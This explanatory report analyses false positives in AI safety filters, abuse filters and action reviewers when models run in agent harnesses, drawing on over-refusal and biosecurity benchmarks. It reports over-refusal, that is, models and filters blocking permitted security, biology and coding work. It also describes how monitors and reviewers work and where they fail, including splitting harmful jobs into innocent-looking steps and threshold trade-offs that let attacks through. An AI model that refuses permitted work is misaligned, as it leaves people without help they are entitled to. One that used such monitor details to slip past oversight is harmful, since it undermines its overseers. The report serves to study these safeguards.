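# False positives in AI safety and abuse filters when models run inside agent harnesses

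## What filters an assistant's requests, and what a harness changes

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, sell access to large language models and try to keep people from using them for serious harm, such as writing malware or growing a pathogen. They do this partly by training the models to decline harmful requests and partly by using classifiers. These are programs, often small language models themselves, that read the main model's inputs and outputs and flag what looks harmful. Both safeguards sometimes let harmful requests through and block legitimate ones. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model or filter rejects a request that the provider's own policy allows.

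Over-refusal is more disruptive when the model works as an agent. Someone who gets a mistaken refusal in a chat window can rephrase the question in a few seconds, but a mistaken refusal forty steps into an unattended job may leave the job half done. An agent harness is the software that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools such as a command line or a web browser, and assembles the text sent to the model at each step. Some harnesses come from the model's own provider, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and others come from third parties, such as OpenClaw, OpenCode, Pi and Cursor. Because the harness writes or collects most of the text in each request, the user may never have seen the words that set off a classifier.

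### The path of a chat request

Suppose someone asks a chat application "How do I kill a Python process?", meaning how to stop a running program. The application sends the provider the question, preceded by a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the application) and any earlier turns of the conversation.

The model may decline a request on its own, which is called a model refusal. It writes the refusal as it would any other answer, because training has made declining the likely continuation. The surrounding text changes that likelihood. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API (the interface for other software) with no system prompt.

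A content filter is a classifier that the provider runs separately from the model. It reads prompts and outputs, and it can block a request or reroute it. When it blocks a request, this is called a provider block, or in some papers an API refusal. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme. (Programmes that loosen filters for users whose identity and work the provider has verified are called trusted access.) A model that rarely over-refuses can therefore still sit behind a filter that blocks many requests. For the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing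 and bias. That result describes how the model answers, but Fable's extra safeguards can also block or reroute a customer's requests.

A filter can delay a reply without refusing the request. OpenAI described an additional automated check on some cybersecurity and biology requests in a help page for its GPT-5.6 models. The reply pauses while the check runs, then either continues or is replaced by the notice "This content can't be shown". Where the option appears, the user can choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without this check.

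An abuse filter acts on the account, using traffic patterns or accumulated flags. OpenAI's filter responds to a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems rate as potentially risky. It may then run additional checks on every request the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. OpenAI planned to apply these checks across Codex and ChatGPT, so activity in one could affect the other. The checks are temporary, but new flagged activity extends them, and a thumbs-down on a mistaken block does not lift them. OpenAI says a notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation. Even so, errors in one layer can affect the other, so a run of false alarms on one legitimate security project could slow the same person's unrelated work.

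### One step of an agent

An agent's request looks quite different by the time it reaches the provider. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account by an OpenAI engineer, traces what happens when a user of the Codex command-line tool types a sentence such as "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md".

Codex inserts up to four messages before that sentence. One describes the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent's commands run, and explains when to ask for permission. Two are optional, one holding developer instructions from a configuration file and the other holding "user instructions" that Codex gathers from several sources. The last gives the current folder and the type of command line. The provider's system message, the tool definitions and a set of model-specific instructions come before all of these. Every message has a role, which indicates how much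 weight its content should have. The gathered instructions and the folder description both have the role "user", although the person typed neither into the conversation, so a classifier that relied on roles would treat both as the person's own words.

The model then either answers or proposes a tool call, here a command to print the README file. Codex runs the command, adds the model's encrypted reasoning, the call and the file's contents to the list, and sends the whole list again, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The loop continues until the model writes a closing message, which can take hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the user replies, Codex sends the history along with the reply.

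Bolin notes that the amount of data sent grows quadratically. If the first request has *b* tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each step adds *k* more, then *n* requests carry *nb* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. In a job of 100 requests, a file that the agent opens after the third request is included in the remaining 97. The exception is compaction, in which Codex replaces the list with a shorter one that represents it once the conversation passes a set length.

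Other harnesses add other material, such as the state of the code repository. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* observes that a growing share of an agent's context persists between sessions, in memory features, project instruction files and shared folders. Web searches and outside connectors also bring in text that neither the user nor the provider wrote. In Claude Code and the desktop agent Cowork, a small classifier can inspect these results before they enter the context.

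A harness may add another classifier, the action reviewer, which judges each proposed tool call before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode has one, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that auto mode is the standard setting on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. An action reviewer's decisions may depend little on whether a topic is dangerous. For example, it may block an agent from deleting old branches of a shared code repository, which has nothing to do with malware or pathogens, because the user never asked for the deletion. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer path. The denial becomes part of the context like any other result, and the loop continues.

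### Where a refusal comes from

What a user of an agent calls "a refusal" can come from the model, a content filter, an action reviewer or an abuse filter. A model refusal arrives as ordinary prose, while a provider block may arrive as an error, a notice or a reply from a weaker model. The user may not notice an action reviewer's denial, because the agent often tries another way. An abuse filter can delay or stop a request whose own text is harmless, so its effects are the hardest to explain from the text alone. If the harness reports only that a step failed, the user cannot tell which of these caused the failure and may wrongly blame the model.

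A fifth mechanism, the harness check, has a commercial purpose. It tests which client software is sending requests so that the provider can enforce its terms or charge the right price, for instance when a subscription covers the provider's own harness but not third-party ones. According to Anthropic's engineers, a request from Cowork looks the same to the server as one from any other API client. To tell clients apart, a provider has to rely on clues in the traffic or on credentials that the client supplies. A harness check does not assess harm, but its false positives also stop legitimate work.

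### Counting the errors

A false positive is a benign item that a classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the classifier flags, here 99 / 9,900, or 1%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, here 10 / 100, or 10%. Anthropic uses the same definitions for its action reviewer and notes that in practice the two rates trade off. A classifier that flags on weaker evidence catches more harm but also stops more legitimate work.

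The chance that a flag is mistaken depends on how common harmful requests are, as well as on the two rates. In the table, 99 of the 189 flags, or 52%, fall on benign requests, even though the classifier correctly passes 99% of benign requests. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful and both rates stayed the same, about 92% of the flags would be mistakes. Harmful requests are rare in most legitimate settings, so most of a filter's flags can be mistakes even when its false-positive rate is low.

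The unit of counting matters just as much, because false positive rates per request, per tool call and per session are different quantities. A 1% rate per request may seem tolerable in chat, but over 100 requests the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, if errors were independent. In an agent session they are not, because each request repeats most of the one before. Errors will tend to cluster, with one session hitting the same block repeatedly while many others have no false positives. Converting one rate into another requires knowing how the errors cluster.

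The labels also depend on the provider's policy. If a provider blocks all help with writing software exploits, it will count blocking a professional tester with a signed contract as correct, but the tester will call it a false positive.

### Over-refusal in single prompts

Researchers first studied over-refusal in single questions to chatbots. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe one-sentence prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts to compare them with ("kill a Python process" against "kill a person"). Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, which the paper attributes to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. Newer models soon answered nearly all of the safe prompts, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harder ones. One language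 model rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones, three others voted to remove any that were still harmful, and 32 models were tested on the resulting 80,000. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, keeping only candidates that at least one model had refused. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of its test prompts.

These percentages do not estimate how often ordinary users meet a refusal. Cui and colleagues say that a random sample of natural prompts yields very few refusals. Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on several prompt collections and got an average refusal rate of 6.2% on OR-Bench and 40.46% on their own collection, so the rate depends heavily on how hard researchers searched for prompts that models refuse.

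Benchmark results also differ on whether safer models refuse more benign requests. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting safe ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the benign ones and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones, while Airavata refused 40.70% and complied with 11.70%, which shows that a model can refuse many requests and still be unsafe. The two studies used different models and measures, so the later result doesn't necessarily overturn the earlier one.

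For agents, the larger problem is that single-prompt tests leave out context. Cui and colleagues tested every model without a system prompt to keep the comparison fair, but a harness always supplies instructions. Röttger and colleagues had already shown how much a system prompt can matter. Removing Llama 2's system prompt lowered its full refusal rate from 38% to 14%, and adding a protective one to a Mistral model raised its rate from 0.8% to 9.6%.

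Conversation history also matters, though the evidence is less clear. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie et al., 2025) gave four models 20 prompts in a row, within fictional or professional scenarios that made each prompt safe. DeepSeek-R1's rate of full compliance fell from 70% over the first five turns to 56% over all twenty. The paper attributes the fall to deviations that build up in the models' earlier answers, but each turn brought a new prompt, so later prompts may have been harder. The dialogues also involved no tools.

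Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, controlled for this by presenting the same 400 harmful requests after zero to twenty ordinary tool tasks. Llama-3.1-8B behaved safely in 5.7% of cases at the start of a session and in 57.8% after twenty tasks, and all seven models tested became safer. The same words can therefore get a different response at a different point in a session, but the experiment did not measure over-refusal, because the requests were harmful.

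*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason not to overestimate such effects. It compared how often eight models refused harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark after one exchange and over a complete agent run. The two rates differed by 0.063 on average, with four models refusing more in the full runs and four refusing less. Single prompts may therefore be a fair guide to how a model treats one harmful task in a fresh session. This result may not extend to a benign task late in a long session, when the context includes other people's files and old tool results.

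All of these experiments concern the model's own behaviour, but an action reviewer or an abuse filter can also stop an agent's work. A list of unrelated prompts can't test either one, because the reviewer needs a proposed tool call to judge and the filter needs an account history.

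## Why agent context makes classifiers misfire

At least six features of agent work can cause a classifier to block a legitimate request. Providers confirm some of them in their documentation. Evidence for the others comes from users and outside researchers, who can see a request's contents and whether it failed, but not how the filter scored it.

### Text the user never wrote

A content filter may react to anything the harness adds to a request. Loukides, who writes for O'Reilly Radar, used a Claude Code skill (a stored set of instructions for a recurring task) to collect technology news every day. After a couple of months, the safeguards on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 model began to block it. When Loukides asked Claude why in another session, Claude cited the skill's description of the website Hacker News, which contained the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". Claude had written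 that description, which Loukides considers inaccurate. After Loukides toned down the wording, Sonnet ran the skill correctly in a new session.

That diagnosis is plausible but unproven. The Claude session that produced it could not see the filter's scores, and the successful run had a fresh history as well as new wording.

Developers have also reported blocks on requests with nothing alarming in them. *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes Anthropic's filter blocking "Write Hello, world!" and a request to change a flag from true to false. The surrounding material probably triggered the filter. A reply from Cursor's side in another thread, *Request blocked by Anthropic*, also gives this explanation, saying that the filter checks the whole chat context and codebase. Cursor only passes the requests on, so it is describing the filter as an informed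 outsider. The same explanation would apply to commit messages and other repository text that a harness attaches.

The format of the added text can matter as much as its content. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors. These are small classifiers that look for instructions planted in outside text, such as an email telling the agent to forward the user's inbox. To get tool outputs that were certainly harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attack present. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. Another, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a banking tool's message, "Password updated." Removing the field names from the AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0%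 to 6.7%, and it still caught almost as many attacks.

*Parallax* (2026) found a similar mismatch with a classifier that was trained on prompt-injection text but used to evaluate an agent's actions. In the strictest configuration, the classifier blocked 14 of 50 legitimate actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, with a confidence of 1.00.

These errors can be avoided. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of those from τ-bench. Liu could not test commercial providers' closed classifiers, so these results show how a filter can misfire on agent text, but not how often OpenAI's or Anthropic's filters do.

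### A flagged passage that stays in the history

Since the harness sends the whole history at every step, a passage that sets off the filter at step 10 is still there at step 11. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, software must reset the conversation after a classifier refuses a request, or the refusals will continue. In Loukides's original session, for example, every later prompt returned the same error, even a request to save the corrected skill. Resending a refused request to the same model usually fails too.

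The damage from a false positive depends partly on the harness. The refusal arrives as a successful response with a special stop reason, so a harness that checks only for errors will miss it. If the harness then adds the next message to the same history, that request will probably be refused too.

Claude Code now handles some of these cases with a fallback. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that when a classifier marks a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 as cybersecurity, the request runs again on the older Opus 4.8. The session then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. The user keeps the conversation, but a single flag can still mean a weaker model for later work unrelated to security.

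### A vocabulary that attackers and defenders share

People who defend computer systems have to talk about attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off ways into a system) and none about log analysis. The researchers call the requests with and without such words semantically equivalent, but they sorted real requests by keyword, so the two groups may also have differed in what they asked for.

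The presence of attack terms and statements of authorization predicted the models' refusals little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.572 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Embeddings, which represent a prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, reached 0.827. This suggests the models were responding to more than particular words. A classifier that has learned meanings therefore won't necessarily avoid false positives, because asking how an attack works in order to stop it is close in meaning to asking how it works in order to use it.

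Those were refusals by the models themselves, in single exchanges. For provider filters in agent sessions, the best evidence on this point comes from biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on routine research tasks and on tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task, which resembles work on antivenoms, calls for peptides that bind to α-cobratoxin, a protein openly named as a toxin. One hazardous task is to help produce a protein. The request uses ordinary laboratory language, and only the attached sequence file shows that the protein is toxic. A filter that relied on the word "toxin" would flag the routine task and miss the hazardous one.

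Across 16 combinations of model and harness, refusal rates on the routine and hazardous tasks had a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to surface text triggering both kinds of refusal, but it could also arise because some providers are stricter about everything. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. This is stronger evidence for the surface-text explanation, because it is hard to explain if the filters were responding to the underlying biology.

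Longer context doesn't necessarily prevent false positives. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a method for judging long agent histories, attributes most false positives in its error analysis to cautious rules that flagged security terms such as "disarm" and "webshell" as violations.

### Facts the classifier does not have

Scanning a server for weaknesses may be routine maintenance if the user owns it and a crime if someone else does, but the request may be worded identically in both cases.

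Anthropic's rules for security work depend on who owns the code and whether the work is for customers, but a folder of code rarely proves who owns it. The *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's trusted access scheme for security work, lets approved organisations work on their own code, products and infrastructure, but requires separate approval to serve customers. Users outside the programme can look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, although classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an exploit works.

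techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry blog post by a product engineer, describes the result. The engineer asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product that the engineer was building. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer could prove control of the product, but a filter reading the session would have had no way to check.

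Telling a model that a request is defensive may not prevent a refusal. In the competition data, the models refused 21.8% of requests that included a claim such as "I'm on the blue team", compared with 11.6% of those without one. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the claims seem to account for most of the difference. One of their hypotheses is that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers who make them falsely. They warn that agents may be especially prone to these refusals, since a harness's system prompt may well describe the agent as an authorised security tool, but they did not test agents.

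Developers deliberately withhold some context from action reviewers. Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's own messages from the transcript given to Claude Code's reviewer, so that neither planted text nor the agent's justifications can influence the decision. But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the job's number, the transcript doesn't show whether the agent found that number or made it up. By default, the reviewer also trusts only the repository in which the agent is working, so a company's own cloud storage counts as external until someone lists it in the settings.

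*Parallax* measured the same problem on a small scale. Besides the 14 blocks by its injection classifier, a second evaluator blocked 4 of the 50 legitimate actions because it could not fully interpret the commands without knowing the agent's state.

### Requests reworded for a subagent

An orchestrating agent can divide a job among subagents, each with its own context. Anthropic confirms that the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message inside a Claude Code subagent. Anthropic is mainly worried about false negatives, because a task that the orchestrator invented would look fully authorised to a reviewer that saw only the subagent's context. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the orchestrator hands it over.

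An orchestrator could also cause false positives if it leaves out a reassuring detail or chooses a more alarming word when it passes a user's request to a subagent. This is an inference made from outside these systems, and the available example is weak. In *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the Antigravity coding tool describes asking for a subagent to "look for bugs, edge cases, and security issues" in the user's own web code. The subagent stopped at once, citing a ban on "vulnerability finding, scanning, or analysis on concrete targets".

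The orchestrator may have turned a general check into a request for a vulnerability scan. But the post does not include the instruction that the subagent received, and the user's request already mentioned security issues. The refusal's wording also suggests that the subagent's model wrote it, so a separate filter may not have been involved.

### Traffic that resembles abuse

An agent left to work through fifty security warnings overnight may send hundreds of similar requests at short intervals. To the provider, this could look like a script probing for weaknesses.

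OpenAI runs account-wide checks that a series of flagged requests can trigger, which confirms part of this mechanism. Because the history is resent, a single alarming file could produce a hundred flags in a session if every request containing it counted separately. It is unclear whether OpenAI counts repeats this way, and the idea that timing alone can raise suspicion is also an inference by outsiders. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes real-time enforcement and efforts to identify new kinds of misuse. Both are compatible with monitoring traffic patterns, but neither shows that Anthropic does so.

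Account suspensions are hard to interpret for the same reason. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI has blocked Codex accounts while many hobbyists were using agents to reverse engineer the software in televisions and 3D printers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially bans this work. The number of requests, their subject, or both may have contributed to the suspensions.

### How false blocks add up over a session

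Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's action reviewer, so a legitimate call has a 99.6% chance of passing. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false block in 100 reviewed calls would be

1 − 0.996^100 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

A session of 100 actions usually contains far fewer than 100 reviewed calls. Claude Code doesn't send file reads, searches or edits inside the project folder to its reviewer. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable reviewer, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer and the rest ran inside the sandbox. At that share, a session of 100 actions would include about seven reviewed calls. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, the session would have about a 3% chance of a false block.

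Errors also tend to cluster, because calls in one session share a history, a project and a user. At a given average rate, clustering means that fewer sessions contain false blocks, but those that do contain more of them. Suppose that a reviewer wrongly blocks 8% of legitimate calls in one project out of twenty, and none in the other nineteen. The average rate is still 0.4%, but only about 5% of sessions with 100 reviewed calls now contain a false block, instead of the 33% expected if errors were independent. Those sessions have eight false blocks each on average. The team on that project would see a false block in almost every long session, so the 0.4% average would seem wrong to them.

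False positives cluster somewhat in Liu's results. The AgentDojo set had 339 harmless tool outputs across 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. If one flagged output stops a task, independent errors at the rates below would stop a little over 70% of tasks of that length.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% |

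Prompt Guard 1 flagged the largest share of outputs but stopped the fewest tasks, so its errors must have been concentrated in fewer tasks. Unequal task lengths may explain part of the gap from 70%. These rates are also much higher than those of the better detectors, so they are useful for studying how errors cluster but not for estimating how often a well-chosen detector would stop work.

Some false positives look random. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Gavranović (2025) described an agent whose plain scheduling commands sometimes set off the jailbreak filter, which looks for attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The same prompt sometimes passed and sometimes failed. A retry may be enough for errors like these.

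Clustered errors matter more because Claude Code limits how many denials an agent can receive. Anthropic says a false block by its action reviewer leads to a single retry, since the agent usually finds another path. But after three denials in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code stops the model and asks the user, or ends the process if it is running unattended. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance that three given legitimate calls would all be blocked would be about one in 16 million. But three false denials in a row are quite possible if the reviewer is wrong about the project and the agent's alternatives resemble its first attempt.

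### How many blocks are correct

A different calculation is needed to judge how often a block stops something dangerous. Take 10,000 reviewed calls and assume that 0.1% of them, or 10, are dangerous. Anthropic's reviewer had a false-negative rate of 17% on real cases in which the agent had overstepped, so it would block about 8 of the 10. At a 0.4% false-positive rate it would also block about 40 of the 9,990 legitimate calls. Only about 8 of 48 blocks, or 17%, would be correct. (It is a coincidence that this equals the false-negative rate.)

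In general, if *p* is the share of dangerous calls, *f* the false-positive rate and *m* the false-negative rate, the share of correct blocks is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Since *p* is a guess here, the table tries three values:

| Share of calls that are dangerous | Correct blocks per 10,000 calls | False blocks per 10,000 calls | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
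| 1% | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |

With these error rates, most blocks are correct only if at least about one call in 200 is dangerous. If 0.1% of calls are dangerous, as assumed, halving the false-positive rate would raise the share of correct blocks from 17% to about 29%, while halving the false-negative rate would raise it only to about 19%.

Lowering a classifier's false-positive rate can make it miss many more attacks, though. When Liu set PIGuard's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of harmless items, it caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark whose inputs resembled PIGuard's training data, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

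A reviewer can be worth having even if most of its blocks are mistakes. Preventing eight serious accidents, such as the deletion of a shared database, easily justifies forty retries. The same error rates would be much harder to defend if each mistaken block ended an hours-long session.

### Whether to score whole conversations

Harmful work can be split into steps that each look innocent, so providers have a good reason to check earlier messages as well as the newest one, even though checking only the newest would reduce many of these problems. An agent might write a destructive script in one step and run it in the next, with a command that doesn't show the script's contents. Anthropic designed its action reviewer to use earlier tool calls for this kind of case. Stealing data can likewise consist of opening, compressing and uploading a file, which are all ordinary actions.

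In the error analysis in *TRACE*, most missed dangers lay in the connections between steps, for instance when text from a tool redirected the agent or when information went to an unauthorised destination. Wintermute and colleagues similarly expect biological misuse to involve many turns, alternating with laboratory results, rather than a single prompt.

Conversation history can also show that an action is legitimate. Anthropic tried a version of its reviewer that received only tool calls, not the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Campbell and colleagues also recommend using more of the conversation, which they hope would help models recognise a defender's intent.

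The case against giving a filter more context is that a longer text gives it more chances to err, and an error can affect everything that follows. Loukides accepts that a series of harmless steps can lead to a hostile action, but questions whether an innocent user should lose the whole context of a project as a result. Extra context also doesn't always make a classifier more accurate. When Liu gave a small detector called Sheltron the user's request as well as the tool output, its false-positive rate more than doubled to 26.0% on AgentDojo and rose from 4.4% to 69.7% on τ-bench. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the detector may not have been trained for it. Anthropic's reviewer also did worse on a test of overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and tool results.

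Still, a defence can take account of an agent's earlier steps without refusing a lot of legitimate work. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tested several defences on 50 benign agent tasks, counting a task as a false positive if it met even one unnecessary refusal. The paper's own method, ReDiR, which uses a safety signal from the whole sequence of steps, had no false positives. A rival method, MAGE, had five, three in ten database tasks and two in ten command-line tasks. Because the test covered only 50 tasks, ReDiR's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

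The case for reading the history seems strong, at least for the user's messages and the agent's actions. Deciding what to do after a flag is harder. An action reviewer can deny one step and let the agent continue, but a content filter has fewer options because the flagged passage remains in every later request. If the filter keeps flagging that passage, one mistake can block a legitimate user for the rest of the session. But ignoring the passage after the first block could let someone who had split a harmful job into pieces carry on.

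## Experiments that separate provider filters from model refusals

A benchmark that counts refusals without recording where each one came from may attribute a filter's decision to the model. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three molecular biology tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at one of them, which was to get DNA orders past the screening that synthesis companies use to catch dangerous sequences. The paper explains that the models "noticed the dual-use nature of the question", meaning that the work could serve either research or harm. But its refusal rate combines errors returned by the provider with refusals by the agent, so a filter may instead have stopped the requests before the models could respond. The same doubt applies to a more ordinary task, designing DNA fragments for a standard cloning method, where Opus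 4.6 refused 58% of attempts.

BioSecBench-Refusal, the biology benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues, records provider blocks and model refusals separately.

### Routine tasks and hidden hazards

Fourteen specialists wrote the benchmark's 61 routine tasks and 46 hazardous ones. Each routine task cites a published study in which the analysis would have been relevant. The hazardous tasks are fictional, and the agent has to transform, compare or interpret the attached data before the danger in it becomes clear.

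The researchers tested 16 model-harness pairs. Four Claude models ran in both Claude Code and Pi, two GPT models ran in both Codex and Pi, and two Grok and two Gemini models ran only in Pi. Every pair attempted all 107 tasks three times, for a total of 5,136 runs. Of these, 4,627 produced a usable verdict. The rest count as not blocked, which may make the published rates slightly too low.

A program first searched each run's raw log for the signature of the provider's filter. This is the stop reason "refusal" for Anthropic, the phrase "limited access to this content for safety reasons" for OpenAI, and "Content violates usage guidelines" for xAI, the maker of Grok. Another language model then read the remaining logs and marked the runs in which the agent itself had declined. According to the paper, all four providers run a filter, but it lists no signature for Google, so the split between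 filter blocks and model refusals is harder to check for Gemini.

The two toxin tasks described earlier show why the filter and the model can reach different decisions. The routine request, for peptides that might neutralise α-cobratoxin, names the toxin before the agent has opened any file. In the hazardous task, the toxin enters the context only when the agent opens the attached file, and it appears there as a string of letters standing for amino acids. A filter would have to recognise the toxin from that sequence or wait until the agent named it. By then the agent would have identified what it was helping to make and could decline on its own.

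### What the filters stopped

Across the 16 pairs, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Claude Opus models refused the most on both. The tendency to refuse routine tasks more often than hazardous ones grew stronger from biosafety level 1 to level 3. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and describe how carefully a laboratory must contain an organism. The benchmark has too few level 4 tasks to show whether the trend continues there. Researchers who work with serious pathogens therefore seem to encounter more of the false positives.

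In most pairs, provider blocks outnumbered model refusals. OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%. These rates can't be used to compare how strict the filter and the model were, because the model could only decline tasks that the filter let through. It declined about one in fifteen of that remaining 60%. Without the filter, its refusal rate could have been anywhere from 4%, if it had accepted everything the filter blocked, to 44%, if it had declined all of it.

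*BioSecBench-Function*, a later benchmark by Wang, Xu and colleagues, found an even sharper split between provider blocks and model refusals. It tested 22 pairs of model and harness on 111 questions about what pathogens, toxins and their variants do, based on published experimental data. Each pair ran three times on each question. For Anthropic's models, 24.6% of runs ended in refusal, and for OpenAI's, 31.4%. Provider blocks accounted for all of the Anthropic refusals and 99.4% of OpenAI's. Claude itself declined none of the runs that got past the filter, so training it to refuse less would not have lowered its refusal rate on these questions.

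xAI's models showed the opposite pattern, with only 9 refusals in 1,332 runs, all by the model. xAI sometimes blocked a single tool call, but the agent could carry on and still answer, so Wang and colleagues did not count those blocks as refusals.

The blocks also changed which model ranked first. Opus 5 in Claude Code had the highest score, 50.3%, when the researchers excluded refused runs. When they counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 42.3%, behind Grok 4.6 in xAI's harness at 44.1%. The second score is closer to what a biologist would experience, although some questions come from dual-use research that a provider may reasonably want to block.

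Relying on the model's own judgement can work better than these results suggest. LatchBio, whose platform runs the BioSecBench tests, later tried an updated Grok 4.6 on BioSecBench-Refusal. It was the only model that refused more than half of the hazardous tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones, and it did so in every harness tested. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model rather than a provider filter. Grok helped with neutralising toxins but declined to redesign them, which is the distinction the cobratoxin task requires. LatchBio gives no exact rates, and a model could pass both thresholds while refusing almost half of the routine tasks.

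### Asking the agent to judge the task

Wintermute and colleagues also used a "meta" framing, in which the agent judges whether a task is acceptable instead of doing it. The agent must answer ACCEPT or REFUSE and choose reasons from a fixed list. Refusing a hazardous task counts as correct only if at least one reason matches a human reviewer's. For a routine task, the correct answer is to accept it and raise no concerns.

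The provider's filter also screens these requests. With GPT-5.5 in Pi, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model refused another 20%, a third of those that reached it. When asked directly to do the work, GPT-5.5 had refused 4%. On the hazardous tasks, GPT-5.5 and the Grok models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6%, compared with 13% when asked directly.

Wintermute and colleagues see this as a preliminary sign that reasoning helps agents find hidden threats. For GPT-5.5, though, the extra caution seems to have done more harm than good. Its own refusals of routine tasks rose by 16 percentage points, while its correct refusals of hazardous ones rose by at most about 7. Telling a model that a task may raise a biosecurity concern probably makes it more cautious about every task.

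The comparison is rough because the filter let so few runs through. The two framings may also have covered different tasks. The stated total of 5,136 runs equals 107 tasks times 16 pairs times three, which is too small for every task to have been run under both framings unless the total omits one of them.

### The same model in different harnesses

BioSecBench-Refusal tested six models in both their makers' harnesses and Pi, so its data could in principle show how much the harness matters. But Wintermute and colleagues do not report a paired comparison or otherwise isolate the harness's effect.

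*BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark, tested the same 16 pairs on 100 tasks from public health work, such as assigning a virus to a lineage or finding drug-resistance genes in a sample. OpenAI's models refused 27% to 29% of the tasks in Pi, but only 8% to 9% of them in Codex. All runs used the same kind of sandbox with the same biology software. The paper doesn't separate provider blocks from model refusals or explain the gap. Codex and Pi give the model different instructions and tools, and they may also reach OpenAI's servers by different routes.

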